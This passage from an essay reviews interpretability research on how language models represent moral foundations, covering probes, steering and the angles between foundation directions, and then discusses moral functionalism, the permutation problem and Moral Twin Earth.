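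Further training changed the geometry differently in different model families. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, and the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, all five gaps shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Because Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer where the base model had done best, some shrinkage was likely even without a real change, so the increases are better evidence than the decreases. Further training also made the Llama vectors more consistent. In the 8-billion-weight model, the vectors pointed the wrong way, with moral posts scoring below non-moral ones, at a third of the layers before further training and at 4 per cent afterwards.

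To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added a foundation's vector to the representation of a questionnaire item, a technique called steering. The added vector was at most 20 per cent of the representation's usual length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's ratings of statements about that foundation rose steadily with the amount added and fell when the researchers subtracted the vector. In the 11 models they checked, steering lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by no more than 2.25 percentage points.

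The count of 68 is limited evidence because, for each combination, the researchers searched all the layers for the one with the best response in the right direction. A success therefore means that at least one layer responded that way. Small changes to a representation usually have roughly linear effects, and these models have dozens of layers, so a random vector might often pass too. The size of the response also varied widely. The largest addition would move a rating by about 0.03 on a five-point scale in the base Mistral model and by about 0.5 in the instruction-trained version.

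A second steering test is more convincing, because Yu and colleagues chose the layer before looking at the results. They steered the models along the difference between care and authority and asked them about general values such as tradition and concern for others. The results had the sign psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases, although some of the 84 are averages of others. The models' descriptions of their own politics moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 cases.

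Sparse autoencoders showed in more detail what the vectors contain. In the instruction-trained Llama model, some features close to the vector for care respond to descriptions of atrocities and others to advice about health. Steering with the ten closest features had a larger effect than steering with the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases. However, the features that the researchers assigned to authority include one for organisational management and one for job titles with the word "assistant". The vector for authority may therefore partly track institutions as a subject, as well as a moral concern about obeying them.

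### Angles between the foundations

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between moral directions for all six foundations in three base models from one laboratory, Ai2. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each foundation, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones and used the probe's weights as the foundation's direction.

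The average cosine similarity between the directions for the six moral concepts was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are mostly distinct but have something in common. The similarities would be close to 1 if the model could only detect that a sentence was about morality, and close to 0 if the six concepts were unrelated. Among six probes for non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and topic, the average was only 0.013.

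The moral directions might have emotion in common, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. One of the non-moral probes was for sentiment, but a single emotional probe cannot show how much six would share. Reblitz-Richardson proposes testing several such probes and leaves the question open.

The choice of neutral sentences matters a great deal. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53. A short calculation shows why. Let *a* and *b* be the average representations for two unrelated concepts and *c* the average for the shared neutral sentences, and suppose all three have length 1 and are at right angles. Then

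(*a* − *c*) · (*b* − *c*) = *a* · *b* − *a* · *c* − *c* · *b* + *c* · *c* = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is 1 ÷ (√2 × √2), or 0.5. The two concepts look related only because we subtracted the same vector from both. Reblitz-Richardson avoids this by giving every foundation its own neutral partners. Yu and colleagues subtract the same average for all five foundations, so the angles between their vectors would be hard to interpret.

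The directions also depend on the sentences used to estimate them. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again from 30 published scenarios, the new direction for each foundation had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original. That is less than the typical similarity between *different* foundations within one set of sentences. Much of this may be noise, since each foundation had only five scenarios, but the exact angles still deserve little trust.

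The table shows the similarities at one layer of the smallest model.

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

If the theory's two groups were real features of the geometry, similarities should be higher within groups than between them. Here the averages are 0.265 within groups and 0.26 between them. Reblitz-Richardson compared the theory's grouping at every layer with all the other ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten divisions in total, so even a first-place ranking would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance, and the test could not have reached the usual 5 per cent threshold on any data. In this model, the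 theory's division never ranked above fourth. This gives no support to the predicted grouping, but a weak tendency towards it remains possible.

These models also do not sort moral text mainly by the foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson had a program cluster the moral sentences without seeing the labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations. The best agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

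### How far the two studies conflict

Yu and colleagues report that the models' moral geometry agrees with human perception, while Reblitz-Richardson finds no sign of the grouping of moral foundations that moral psychology predicts. These conclusions are about different things. Yu and colleagues' main test is whether a model can distinguish posts about a single foundation, such as loyalty, from non-moral posts. Reblitz-Richardson's probes pass a similar test with near-perfect scores, though on much easier sentences. The predicted grouping is about how the foundations relate to one another.

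Yu and colleagues examined those relations and did not find the theory's two groups either. For each pair of foundations, they built a vector from the difference between the two sets of scenarios and measured how well it separated the corresponding Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. Typically, care is on one side, sanctity is on the other, and fairness, loyalty and authority are together in between.

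The remaining disagreement is about sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson's clustering most often put care and sanctity together, at 10 of 16 layers in the smallest model, whereas Yu and colleagues usually found sanctity on its own. This difference may be partly an effect of the method, because a clustering program has to put every item somewhere, so two foundations that are close to nothing else can end up together. In the table above, care and sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations (0.23 and 0.24), loyalty and authority are the closest pair, and fairness is closer to authority than to care, which matches Yu and colleagues' pattern. But these differences amount to a few hundredths at one layer of one small model, so the agreement is only suggestive.

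Neither study shows that the models have misrepresented human morality. Yu and colleagues cite surveys from different societies in which people's answers do not reliably fall into the theory's two groups, so the prediction itself may be wrong. They also warn that their results describe how language models organise moral language and do not test the theory as an account of human judgment.

### Whether different models share a moral geometry

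Convergence is a claim about how similar pairs of models are, but neither study computes a similarity score between two models. Yu and colleagues place the distance tables for their 14 models side by side, and Reblitz-Richardson compares averages across three models. Apparently nobody has yet published such a score for moral concepts specifically.

The recurring patterns in Yu and colleagues' tables are some evidence of shared neighbour structure, but weaker evidence than 14 independent models would provide, because the models come in pairs with the same early training. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in every model except the two in one pair, so six of the seven pairs follow this pattern. If each pair were an independent coin toss, at least six would follow it about one time in sixteen. Loyalty and authority are close in every model, which is stronger evidence, but all the models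 learned from overlapping collections of text.

A direct test would give two models the same moral sentences, measure their neighbour overlap or CKA, and shuffle the sentences to find the chance level. It would have to compare individual sentences, not only the foundations, because with five foundations, two unrelated models would give a foundation the same nearest neighbour one time in four by chance. Repeating the test with non-moral sentences would show whether the models' representations are more or less similar for morality than for other subjects.

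### The same geometry with opposite choices

Suppose such a test found perfect agreement. The two models could still make opposite choices. Let both represent helping and lying as

helping = (1, 0.2), lying = (−1, 0.3)

Each model's readout scores an act by taking a weighted sum of its two numbers, and the model chooses the act with the higher score. The first model's weights are (1, 0), so helping scores 1, lying scores −1, and the model helps. The second model's weights are (−1, 0), which reverses the sign of every score, so it lies, and it would rank any larger set of acts in the opposite order from the first model.

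The distance between helping and lying is √(2² + 0.1²), or about 2.00, in both models. The coordinates are also identical here, so even the strictest measure, which matches the networks unit by unit, would give a perfect score. The problem is that these measures compare only representations and leave out the readout, so it would remain even if the common ones stopped ignoring rotations.

This is unsurprising if we think about people. A swindler needs to recognize lies as well as an honest person does, and may be better at telling a harmless omission from a serious deception. The two differ in how they use that knowledge.

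The difference in readout is more than a matter of coordinates, because reflecting the representations to reverse the readout would change their positions in the table. Reflecting the first axis turns helping into (−1, 0.2) and lying into (1, 0.3).

| Representations | Readout | Score for helping | Score for lying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | Helping |
| Original | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | Lying |
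| Reflected | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | Helping |
| Reflected | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | Lying |

The distances are the same in all four rows. The first and third rows describe one system in two coordinate systems. If we reflect the representations and the readout together, nothing about the system's behaviour changes. For any rotation or reflection *Q*, representation *h* and readout *w*,

(*Qw*) · (*Qh*) = *w* · *h*

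The first and second rows describe different systems because only the readout has changed. Two systems agree in both respects if a single *Q* maps the first system's representations onto the second's and the first readout onto the second. No *Q* does this for the first two rows. Their representations already match and point in enough different directions that only the identity preserves them, but the readouts match only after a reflection.

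So although identical outputs can guarantee that two classifiers' representations are linearly related, identical representations do not guarantee identical outputs.

In a real network, the readout consists of many layers, and researchers can compare the representations in each of them, which can reveal that two systems differ. If we add a third act, staying silent, at (0.5, 0.1), and the next layer replaces negative scores with zero, the scores for helping, lying and silence become 1, 0 and 0.5 in the first system and 0, 1 and 0 in the second. Silence is now midway between the other acts in the first system and in the same place as helping in the second, so the geometries no longer match. But the distances alone do not show which system prefers to help.

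### Measuring what a system does with a moral distinction

Steering can reveal differences between systems that the distances between their representations don't show. Adding a small amount of the vector (1, 0) to a representation raises scores in the system with the readout (1, 0) and lowers them in the system with the readout (−1, 0). Yu and colleagues' steering results are therefore more relevant to what a model favours than their geometric results are.

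One of their comparisons resembles the example. When they steered the instruction-trained Mistral model from authority towards care, all seven measures of its values and politics moved in the predicted direction. In the base version, all seven moved the opposite way. Further training had also changed the geometry, and the base model responded only weakly to steering of any kind, so this is not a clean case of equal geometry with opposite readouts. Still, a direction found by the same method and given the same name can have opposite effects in closely related models.

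Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closest to comparing readouts across models. For each word, they estimated the vector that, when added to a representation partway through the network, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They compared how 23 language models from five families arrange these vectors for 1,456 common words. In late layers the average similarity (CKA) was 0.78, against 0.002 with the words shuffled. The vectors that the models use in their last step scored 0.64 on their own, so the earlier layers contribute to the agreement. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words also transferred the vectors for other words from one model to another, where they steered the output almost as well as with the best linear map.

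So language models share some of the geometry of their readouts as well as of their representations, but these two results do not imply that the models make the same choices. In the example, suppose one model has the readout vectors (1, 0) for "help" and (−1, 0) for "lie", and the other model has them swapped. The angle between the two vectors is the same in both models, so the readouts match perfectly if we compare only how they relate to each other within each model. Murphy and Brostow note that the product of a readout vector with a change in the representation stays fixed when the coordinates change. One would therefore have to check whether the same rotation aligns both the representations and the readouts.

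Their vocabulary was also general rather than specifically moral, and producing a word is different from favouring what it stands for. A model may be likely to write "lying" because it is producing a sentence that condemns lying.

Models differ in their moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different developers weight the moral foundations in systematically different ways when judging scenarios, although most give care and fairness more weight relative to the other three than people do. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' answers to moral questions in several languages. The models relied on much the same ethical frameworks in each language, most often utilitarian ones, but their verdicts differed between languages. Both studies examine what models write, so they leave open whether the models had the same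 moral geometry when their verdicts differed.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models represent a moral conflict before they resolve it. The evidence comes from probes for dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. About 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated foundations, and its own two contributed about equally. This suggests that neither foundation dominates. But the probes learned only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, which doesn't require detecting a verdict. The model may have represented a verdict in a direction that the probes ignored.

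### Telling good from bad by the geometry alone

Moral opposites may be close together in a model that learned from text, unlike helping and lying, which were far apart in the example. Such a model tends to give similar representations to words that fit the same contexts, and "good" and "bad" can both complete "That was a … idea" or "The weather was …". Suppose each word has two coordinates, the first for evaluation and the second for the kind of word, with "good" at (0.3, 3), "bad" at (−0.3, 3) and "table" at (0, −3). Then "good" is 0.6 from "bad" and about 6 from "table".

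If real representations are like this, we can learn especially little about ethics from agreement about broad neighbourhoods. Two models could both place "good" and "bad" close together, because people use both words to evaluate things, without agreeing at all on how the two differ. The evidence of convergence is also strongest for this coarse neighbour structure.

However, good and bad may not be symmetrical, since people tend to judge good things to be more alike than bad things. *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity* (Koch, Alves and colleagues, 2016) presents the main evidence, and *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity* (Alves, 2016) summarises it. In six studies, people arranged words or other items on a screen by similarity, and in every study they placed the positive items closer to one another than the negative ones. Ratings of about 1,000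 pictures showed the same pattern.

The asymmetry also shows up in text, where a language model could learn it. For 40 evaluative words, the researchers counted how often each pair occurred together on web pages, and used a simple statistical method to compare the words' contexts in passages from 738 books. By both measures, the positive words were more similar to each other than the negative words were. The similarities from books correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings.

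Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017), in *Why good is more alike than bad*, argue that the asymmetry arises because good qualities are usually moderate. Soup can have too little salt or too much, with only one good range between them. If we put the soup with too little salt at −1, the good soup at 0 and the soup with too much at 1, each bad soup is 1 away from the good one and 2 away from the other bad one. Some virtues fit the same pattern. Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness, which are less like each other than either is like courage.

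An asymmetry of this kind could help tell the poles apart. If the good and bad acts formed two clusters of exactly the same shape, we could swap the labels and the distances would fit just as well. But if three good acts lie at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 on an axis and three bad ones at −1, −2 and −3, the good acts are still the tighter cluster after we reflect the axis. Someone who knew that good things tend to be more alike could then pick out the good cluster without labels. That knowledge would have to come from outside the geometry, as the pairing of captions with pictures does.

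It is uncertain how reliable this clue would be for morality. The asymmetry concerns positive and negative things in general, so a tight cluster might contain pleasant holidays along with kind acts. Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz (2022), in *Is good more alike than bad?*, point to evidence for the opposite effect, in which people see greater differences among the options they like. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2019), in *The differential similarity of positive and negative information*, consider whether people's feelings produce the asymmetry when they make the judgments. The word counts suggest that the asymmetry is not only an effect of laboratory ratings, but people with feelings also wrote the books and web pages. The statistics of text make it plausible that language models have the same asymmetry, but the two studies of moral foundations did not test for it.

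Even a perfectly reliable asymmetry would identify only the acts people call good. A system with the readout (−1, 0) could have the same tight cluster of good acts as one with the readout (1, 0), but would give every act in that cluster a low score.

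## Moral functionalism as an existing structural account of morality

Moral functionalism holds that words such as "right", "fair" and "good" get their meaning from their place in a network of claims. The network includes links to behaviour, which are missing from the geometry of a language model's representations. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed the view in the 1990s, modelling it on a theory about the mind in which "pain" means roughly whatever state injury usually causes and usually makes people cry out. It is the closest thing in ethics to the Ramsey-sentence form of structural realism.

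### Three kinds of claim

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start from common morality (they call it folk morality), the moral beliefs and habits of reasoning that ordinary people have. They sort its claims into three kinds:

- Input clauses lead from descriptions without moral words to moral verdicts. Killing is typically wrong, for example.
- Internal role clauses connect moral words with one another. Many people accept that doing what is best is always permissible.
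- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Jackson and Pettit's main argument is that these are the claims people dispute when they debate an ethical theory. Critics of utilitarianism object that it could allow the punishment of innocent people, that it demands the best act however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live by it. Each objection concerns a different kind of clause. Utilitarians try to explain the conflicts away, and if they could explain them all away, Jackson and Pettit think, they would have nothing left to prove. Moral functionalism explains why, since on that view a property is rightness if it satisfies the clauses.

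Someone could accept this account of the debate and still say that fit with our considered beliefs is only evidence for a moral theory, and does not give moral words their meanings. Jackson and Pettit ask what else could. Intending to use a word as others do is not enough, because one can intend this and fail.

### A toy version

Mark van Roojen (1995), reviewing an earlier paper by Jackson and Pettit, gives examples of the platitudes they have in mind. Four claims of this sort make a very small moral theory:

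1. An outcome that people settle by drawing lots is usually fair.
2. Other things being equal, a fair outcome is better than an unfair one.
3. The right act is the available act with the best outcome.
4. People who believe that an act is right are usually inclined to do it.

The first is an input clause and the last an output clause. The third is controversial, but it will do for an example.

To turn the theory into a definition, we join the claims into one long sentence, T(right, fair, good), and replace the three moral words with variables. The sentence T(*x*, *y*, *z*) then reads:

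1. An outcome that people settle by drawing lots usually has *y*.
2. Other things being equal, an outcome with *y* has more *z* than an outcome without it.
3. The act with *x* is the available act whose outcome has the most *z*.
4. People who believe that an act has *x* are usually inclined to do it.

The Ramsey sentence says that some properties fit this description:

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* T(*x*, *y*, *z*)

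Rightness is whatever fills the first place, so for any act *a*:

*a* is right if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* [*a* has *x* & T(*x*, *y*, *z*)]

No moral word appears after "if and only if". The definitions of "fair" and "good" are the same except that they use "has *y*" and "has *z*". The definitions are not circular, even though we explained each word through the others, because they replace all three words at once. Descriptive phrases such as "drawing lots" stay in the sentence, just as "click" stayed in Grover Maxwell's sentence about radium.

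A utilitarian might propose that *x* is producing the most happiness, *y* is coming about in a way that gives everyone's interests equal weight, and *z* is happiness. Drawing lots gives everyone's interests equal weight, and outcomes reached in that way plausibly contain more happiness. The third clause holds automatically. The fourth is doubtful, because many people believe that giving away most of their income would produce the most happiness but feel no inclination to do it.

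A structural realist believes a theory's Ramsey sentence is true. Moral functionalists use the Ramsey sentence of a moral theory to define moral words, which leaves open whether anything is right. Jackson and Pettit note that someone could insist that believing an act right must *guarantee* wanting to do it, argue that no property works like that, and conclude that nothing is right. They doubt that conclusion because moral language is so useful for settling conflicts that its words are unlikely to refer to nothing. If nothing satisfies a clause of the definition, they would rather relax the clause, as physicists kept the word "atom" but stopped requiring atoms to be indivisible.

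### The permutation problem

Michael Smith took a similar approach in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He later recalled that he followed Jackson, Pettit and David Lewis in putting ordinary moral concepts at the centre of the book. However, *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties* (Majors 2005) notes that Smith agreed with Jackson except on one important point, the permutation problem, which is that a network of definitions may fit equally well when its terms are swapped.

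Smith introduced the problem with colour words. Take six hues arranged in a circle: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet. We might try to define them by two kinds of platitude. Each hue lies between its two neighbours, and a thing has a given hue if it looks that way to people with normal sight in daylight. Replacing the colour words with variables gives:

- *c*₂ lies between *c*₁ and *c*₃, *c*₃ lies between *c*₂ and *c*₄, and so on round the circle.
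- A thing has *c*₁ if it looks to have *c*₁ to people with normal sight in daylight, and likewise for the other five.

We meant *c*₁ to be red, but orange fits just as well if *c*₂ is yellow, *c*₃ is green and so on, with red in last place. Any of the six hues can come first, and we can go round the circle in either direction, so there are twelve ways to fill the places. If a thing counts as red when its hue comes first in *at least one* of these ways, then everything with one of the six hues counts as red. If the definition instead requires that there be only one way to fill the places, nothing counts as red.

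Examples can fix each colour's place on the circle. Adding "ripe tomatoes are red" leaves two of the twelve assignments, one for each direction round the circle. Adding "the daytime sky is blue" as well leaves one. Adding "grass is green" instead would still leave two, because green is opposite red and keeps its place when the direction is reversed.

Moral words have the same problem if we define them only through one another. Suppose the network contains two internal clauses:

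- No act is both right and wrong.
- Acts with good outcomes tend to be right, and acts with bad outcomes tend to be wrong.

If we swap "right" with "wrong" and "good" with "bad", we get the same two claims in a different order, so nothing in this network distinguishes right from wrong. The two systems in the previous section that had identical representations and opposite readouts had a similar symmetry.

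Jackson and Pettit's other clauses break the symmetry between "right" and "wrong". Swapping the two terms turns the input clause into the claim that killing is typically right, and the output clause into the claim that people are usually inclined to do what they believe is wrong. Both claims are false, so the clauses about descriptions and behaviour fix which term is which, as the tomato and the sky did for the colours.

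How well the anchors hold depends on which words count as moral. People often fail to do what they think is right, so a careful output clause might say that *rational* people are inclined to do it. Van Roojen asks whether words like "rational" and "reason" are evaluative too. If they are, they also become variables:

People who have *w* and believe that an act has *x* are inclined to do it.

Now let *x* be wrongness and *w* be spite. Spiteful people are sometimes inclined to do an act because they believe it is wrong, so the clause no longer clearly rules out the swap. "Killing is wrong unless there is a good reason for it" is weakened in the same way. "Killing is typically wrong" still works, because it needs no evaluative qualification. So the anchoring reply succeeds to the extent that we can state the input and output clauses in purely descriptive terms.

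Smith avoided the problem by analysing right acts in terms of what we would want if we were fully rational, while keeping "rational" as an evaluative term. His analysis therefore gives up the complete reduction that Jackson and Pettit wanted.

### Satisfied many times over

Even with firm anchors, quite different sets of properties might fit the network, whereas Jackson's definitions assume that exactly one does. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that if common morality is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, several things may satisfy it.

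In the toy theory, for example, the utilitarian filled the places with properties connected with happiness. We could also let *z* be social peace, *x* be doing the most to keep the peace, and *y* be resulting from a rule that everyone knew in advance, such as drawing lots. Outcomes that follow a known rule cause fewer quarrels, and people are usually inclined to do what they believe will keep the peace. These properties fit the four clauses about as well as the utilitarian's.

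Suppose a town council must decide whether to allow a festival that would delight thousands of people but start a few fights. Allowing it would produce the most happiness, and banning it would best preserve peace. By the definition above, both acts are right, because each has the property that fills the first place under some way of filling the places. But the third clause allows only one right act. If the definition required that there be only one way of filling the places, neither act would be right.

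The obvious remedy is to add clauses to the theory. "Pleasure is good" counts against the peace reading, and "it is wrong to punish an innocent person to please a crowd" counts against the happiness reading. But each addition makes it more likely that nothing satisfies the whole theory. According to Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, moral functionalists respond by requiring the properties to satisfy common morality only "near enough". This makes it easier for something to count as rightness, but it also allows more rival candidates.

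A moral functionalist could choose whichever properties fit best, in which case only ties would cause trouble. Or they could say that an act is definitely right if it is right on every good way of filling the places. Helping a lost child would probably meet this standard, while the festival case would have no definite answer. Jackson and Pettit are willing to accept some such indeterminacy. Williamson's objection is most serious for people who expect common morality to settle every moral question.

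### Whether the role-fillers are natural

The definition of rightness leaves open what kind of property fills the place. Van Roojen asks why it should be a natural one. G. E. Moore, for example, could have said that the property filling that place is non-natural. Van Roojen also finds "natural" hard to define. If natural properties are the non-evaluative ones, then evaluative properties are by definition not natural. On any more substantial definition, the things that turn out to be non-natural might have evaluative properties too.

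Jackson and Pettit (1995) reply in *Comments On Van Roojen* that it is probably best to avoid the word "natural". They claim that moral properties are descriptive, meaning that we can ascribe them without using moral or evaluative words. Their argument relies on supervenience, the principle that possible worlds that are descriptively identical are also morally identical.

In a small example, Ann has borrowed a knife, and its owner wants it back. The owner is either calm or threatening to stab someone, and Ann either returns the knife or keeps it, which makes four possible situations. Suppose she acts rightly if she returns it to a calm owner or keeps it from a threatening one. Then "Ann acts rightly" is true in exactly the same situations as:

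Ann returns the knife and the owner is calm, or Ann keeps the knife and the owner is threatening.

The second sentence contains no moral words. We could in principle replace any moral claim in the same way, by fully describing every world in which it is true and joining the descriptions with "or". Supervenience guarantees that this works, because no world on the list can have a descriptive twin in which the moral claim is false. Jackson and Pettit admit that this does not prove that moral properties are descriptive, but they think it makes a very strong case.

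Williamson denies that Jackson's supervenience principle establishes even that each moral property always applies to the same things as some descriptive property. He says stronger principles would establish this but are more doubtful. One gap is that the principle is about whole worlds, so by itself it does not obviously exclude two acts in one world that are descriptively alike but morally different. Majors grants that a descriptive equivalent always exists, although it may be infinitely long, but he argues that constraints on natural kinds mean we cannot conclude that moral properties are descriptive or natural.

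Jackson and Pettit also concede part of van Roojen's point in their reply. A descriptive property need not be one that scientists study. If there were immaterial souls that felt pain, their pain would be descriptive in this sense. So moral functionalism leaves the nature of rightness largely open, just as a Ramsey sentence in physics leaves open the nature of light.

### Moral Twin Earth

The objections so far concern a single moral theory. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what happens when two communities have different theories. They adapted Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where a different substance fills the lakes and people call it "water". When a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local denies it, they are not really disagreeing, because they are talking about different substances.

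Dunaway (2021), in *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk*, quotes the moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment. On Earth, the properties that regulate people's use of "right" and "good" fit a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use these words to evaluate acts and institutions, but the properties that regulate their use fit a deontological theory, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions. Suppose an Earthling says it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling denies it. Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree.

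Horgan and Timmons first directed the Moral Twin Earth argument at Richard Boyd's causal theory, in which a moral word refers to the properties that causally regulate its use, and later at Jackson's theory as well. If each community's theory defines "right", the word picks out one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth, and both speakers may be telling the truth. The input clauses, which solved the permutation problem, cause this difficulty because they differ between the two planets. Expressivists can explain the disagreement more easily as a conflict between the speakers' attitudes to the sacrifice.

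Actual disputes can look much the same. In one of Robinson's dialogues, two people argue about assisted dying. One person's concept of rightness makes human life sacrosanct, and the other's gives priority to well-being and autonomy. Robinson compares them with two people who disagree about whether a room has a sofa because only one of them counts a divan as a sofa. The sofa dispute is merely verbal, but the one about assisted dying seems real. Robinson concludes that people can disagree in a sense even when their claims do not contradict each other.

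Jackson and Pettit hope that such differences will mostly disappear. They define moral words by mature common morality, the theory people would reach after facing the inconsistencies in their current morality and giving up attitudes that do not survive reflection. If people converged, they would all mean the same thing by moral words. Robinson replies that moral debate might never end, or might end in a theory people *should* not have reached. To exclude the second possibility, moral functionalists would need standards for good moral reasoning that people already accept. Jackson and Pettit admit that there may be several mature theories and that some moral disputes would then be verbal. They add that every account of moral language has to allow for this, because it is an empirical question whether two people mean the same thing by a word.

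Another reply is that the properties on both planets may fill the same, more general role. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) gives the example of satisfying human needs. People in the Americas once met their nutritional needs with potatoes, maize and game, while people in Southeast Asia met theirs with rice, fish and roots. Perhaps consequentialist and deontological codes are likewise two ways of meeting our social needs. If "right" refers to whatever meets those needs, both communities are talking about the same thing.

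But both codes might meet the needs perfectly. The two communities would then keep giving different verdicts even if they knew everything relevant, and neither would be mistaken about needs. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* argues that this is likely, because functional roles can usually be filled in more than one way. So the reply gives the two communities a common subject but brings back Williamson's problem of multiple satisfaction.

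### Reference magnets and moral knowledge

Realists can also deny that usage alone determines what a word refers to. According to Lewis and Theodore Sider, natural or fundamental properties are "reference magnets", which words tend to refer to even when another property fits people's usage slightly better. Dunaway (2013), in *Realism and Fundamentality in Ethics and Elsewhere*, argues that if moral properties are highly fundamental, this explains how both communities can be talking about the same property. He discusses two similar earlier proposals, van Roojen's appeal to naturalness and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's moral kinds. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord compares moral kinds to natural kinds like water. People's beliefs do not determine what belongs to a moral kind, so people with very different moral beliefs can still disagree about the same kind.

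To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a word refers to whichever property has the highest total for fit with usage and naturalness. The two candidates for "ought" are obligation and obligation\*, a property from one of Dunaway's examples that belongs to whatever would be best, whether or not anyone can realistically do it. Let obligation score 8 for naturalness and obligation\* 4.

| Community | Fit with obligation | Fit with obligation\* | Totals | "Ought" refers to |
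|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | 9 | 6 | 17 and 10 | Obligation |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 14 and 13 | Obligation |
| Third | 4 | 9 | 12 and 13 | Obligation\* |

The first two communities refer to the same property, so they disagree when one says that people ought to do something and the other denies it. In the third community, usage differs so much that the reference changes. Dunaway calls moral terms "moderately semantically stable" because their reference stays the same through many changes of usage, but not all.

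He then sets out an argument that this moderate stability threatens moral knowledge:

1. "Ought" could have referred to something other than obligation.
2. We could easily have lived in a community where it did.
3. In that case we could easily have had false beliefs about what we ought to do.
4. A belief that could easily have been false in this way is not knowledge.

Suppose people are obliged to give 10 per cent of their income to charity but not 25 per cent, and giving 25 per cent is obligatory\*. In a community whose "ought" refers to obligation\*, someone who accepts the sentence "it is not the case that people ought to give 25 per cent" has a false belief. If we could easily have been in that community, our belief that giving 25 per cent isn't obligatory is true partly by luck.

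The person in the other community has a false belief about obligation\*, not obligation. The argument therefore depends on the further assumption that a false belief about a different property counts against ours if it was formed in a similar way. Dunaway also recognises that a word can change its reference harmlessly. If we had used "ought" to mean "cat", we would not have had false moral beliefs as a result.

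Reference magnetism can make harmful changes more likely. In the table, the reference changes when the fit with obligation drops from 6 to 4. In a community near that point, a small change in how some people use "ought" could change what everyone's beliefs are about, even though most people would still accept the same sentences. Stronger magnets would make such changes rarer, but they could leave a community with many false moral beliefs. The second community is probably in this position, because its usage fits obligation\* better, and we could be too without knowing it.

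Justin Clarke-Doane thinks the debate about reference misses the main problem. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson suggests that one community's moral predicates may be more natural than the other's. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right, and what is "right" in the Twin Earthlings' sense, but still has to decide which to act on. Learning that one property is more natural would not obviously help, since it is unclear why naturalness should matter to that decision.

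### Where the problems match Newman's

To apply Newman's construction to the toy moral theory, we count any set of things as a property. Let *y* be the set of outcomes that people settled by drawing lots. Let *z* be an invented ranking that puts these outcomes above all others, and let *x* be the set of acts that lead to the highest-ranked outcome available. These definitions make the first three clauses true, whatever the acts and outcomes are like.

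The fourth clause is harder to satisfy, because people must be able to believe that an act has *x*, and that belief must influence what they do. Nobody has beliefs about most arbitrary sets of acts. Jackson and Pettit also expect moral words to pick out properties that people can reason about and whose promotion helps communities. The output clause therefore plays a similar role to Smithson's requirement that unobservable relations help to produce what we observe.

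A critic could reply that people believe that an act has *x* whenever they call it "right", whichever set *x* is. The fourth clause would then be true of any set, and the moral theory would be almost empty, as Newman said purely structural claims are. To avoid this, moral functionalists need an account of what makes a belief be about one property rather than another, and the network alone does not provide it.

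The other objections in this debate concern uniqueness rather than existence. A structural realist in physics claims only that something has the structure, which could be true of several things, but a moral functionalist uses the structure as a definition and so needs exactly one thing to fit it. Newman's construction would also produce many things that fit, but it relies on invented sets, whereas Williamson's objection uses happiness and peace, which are ordinary properties.

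| Problem | Source of the rival | Do clauses about descriptions and behaviour help? | Does naturalness help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman's objection | Invented sets | Not if the sets can be made to fit them | Yes |
| Permutation | The same properties in different places | Yes | No |
| Multiple satisfaction | Different ordinary properties | If they exclude all but one | If one is more natural |
| Moral Twin Earth | Another community's theory | No, because they differ between communities | If one property is much more natural |

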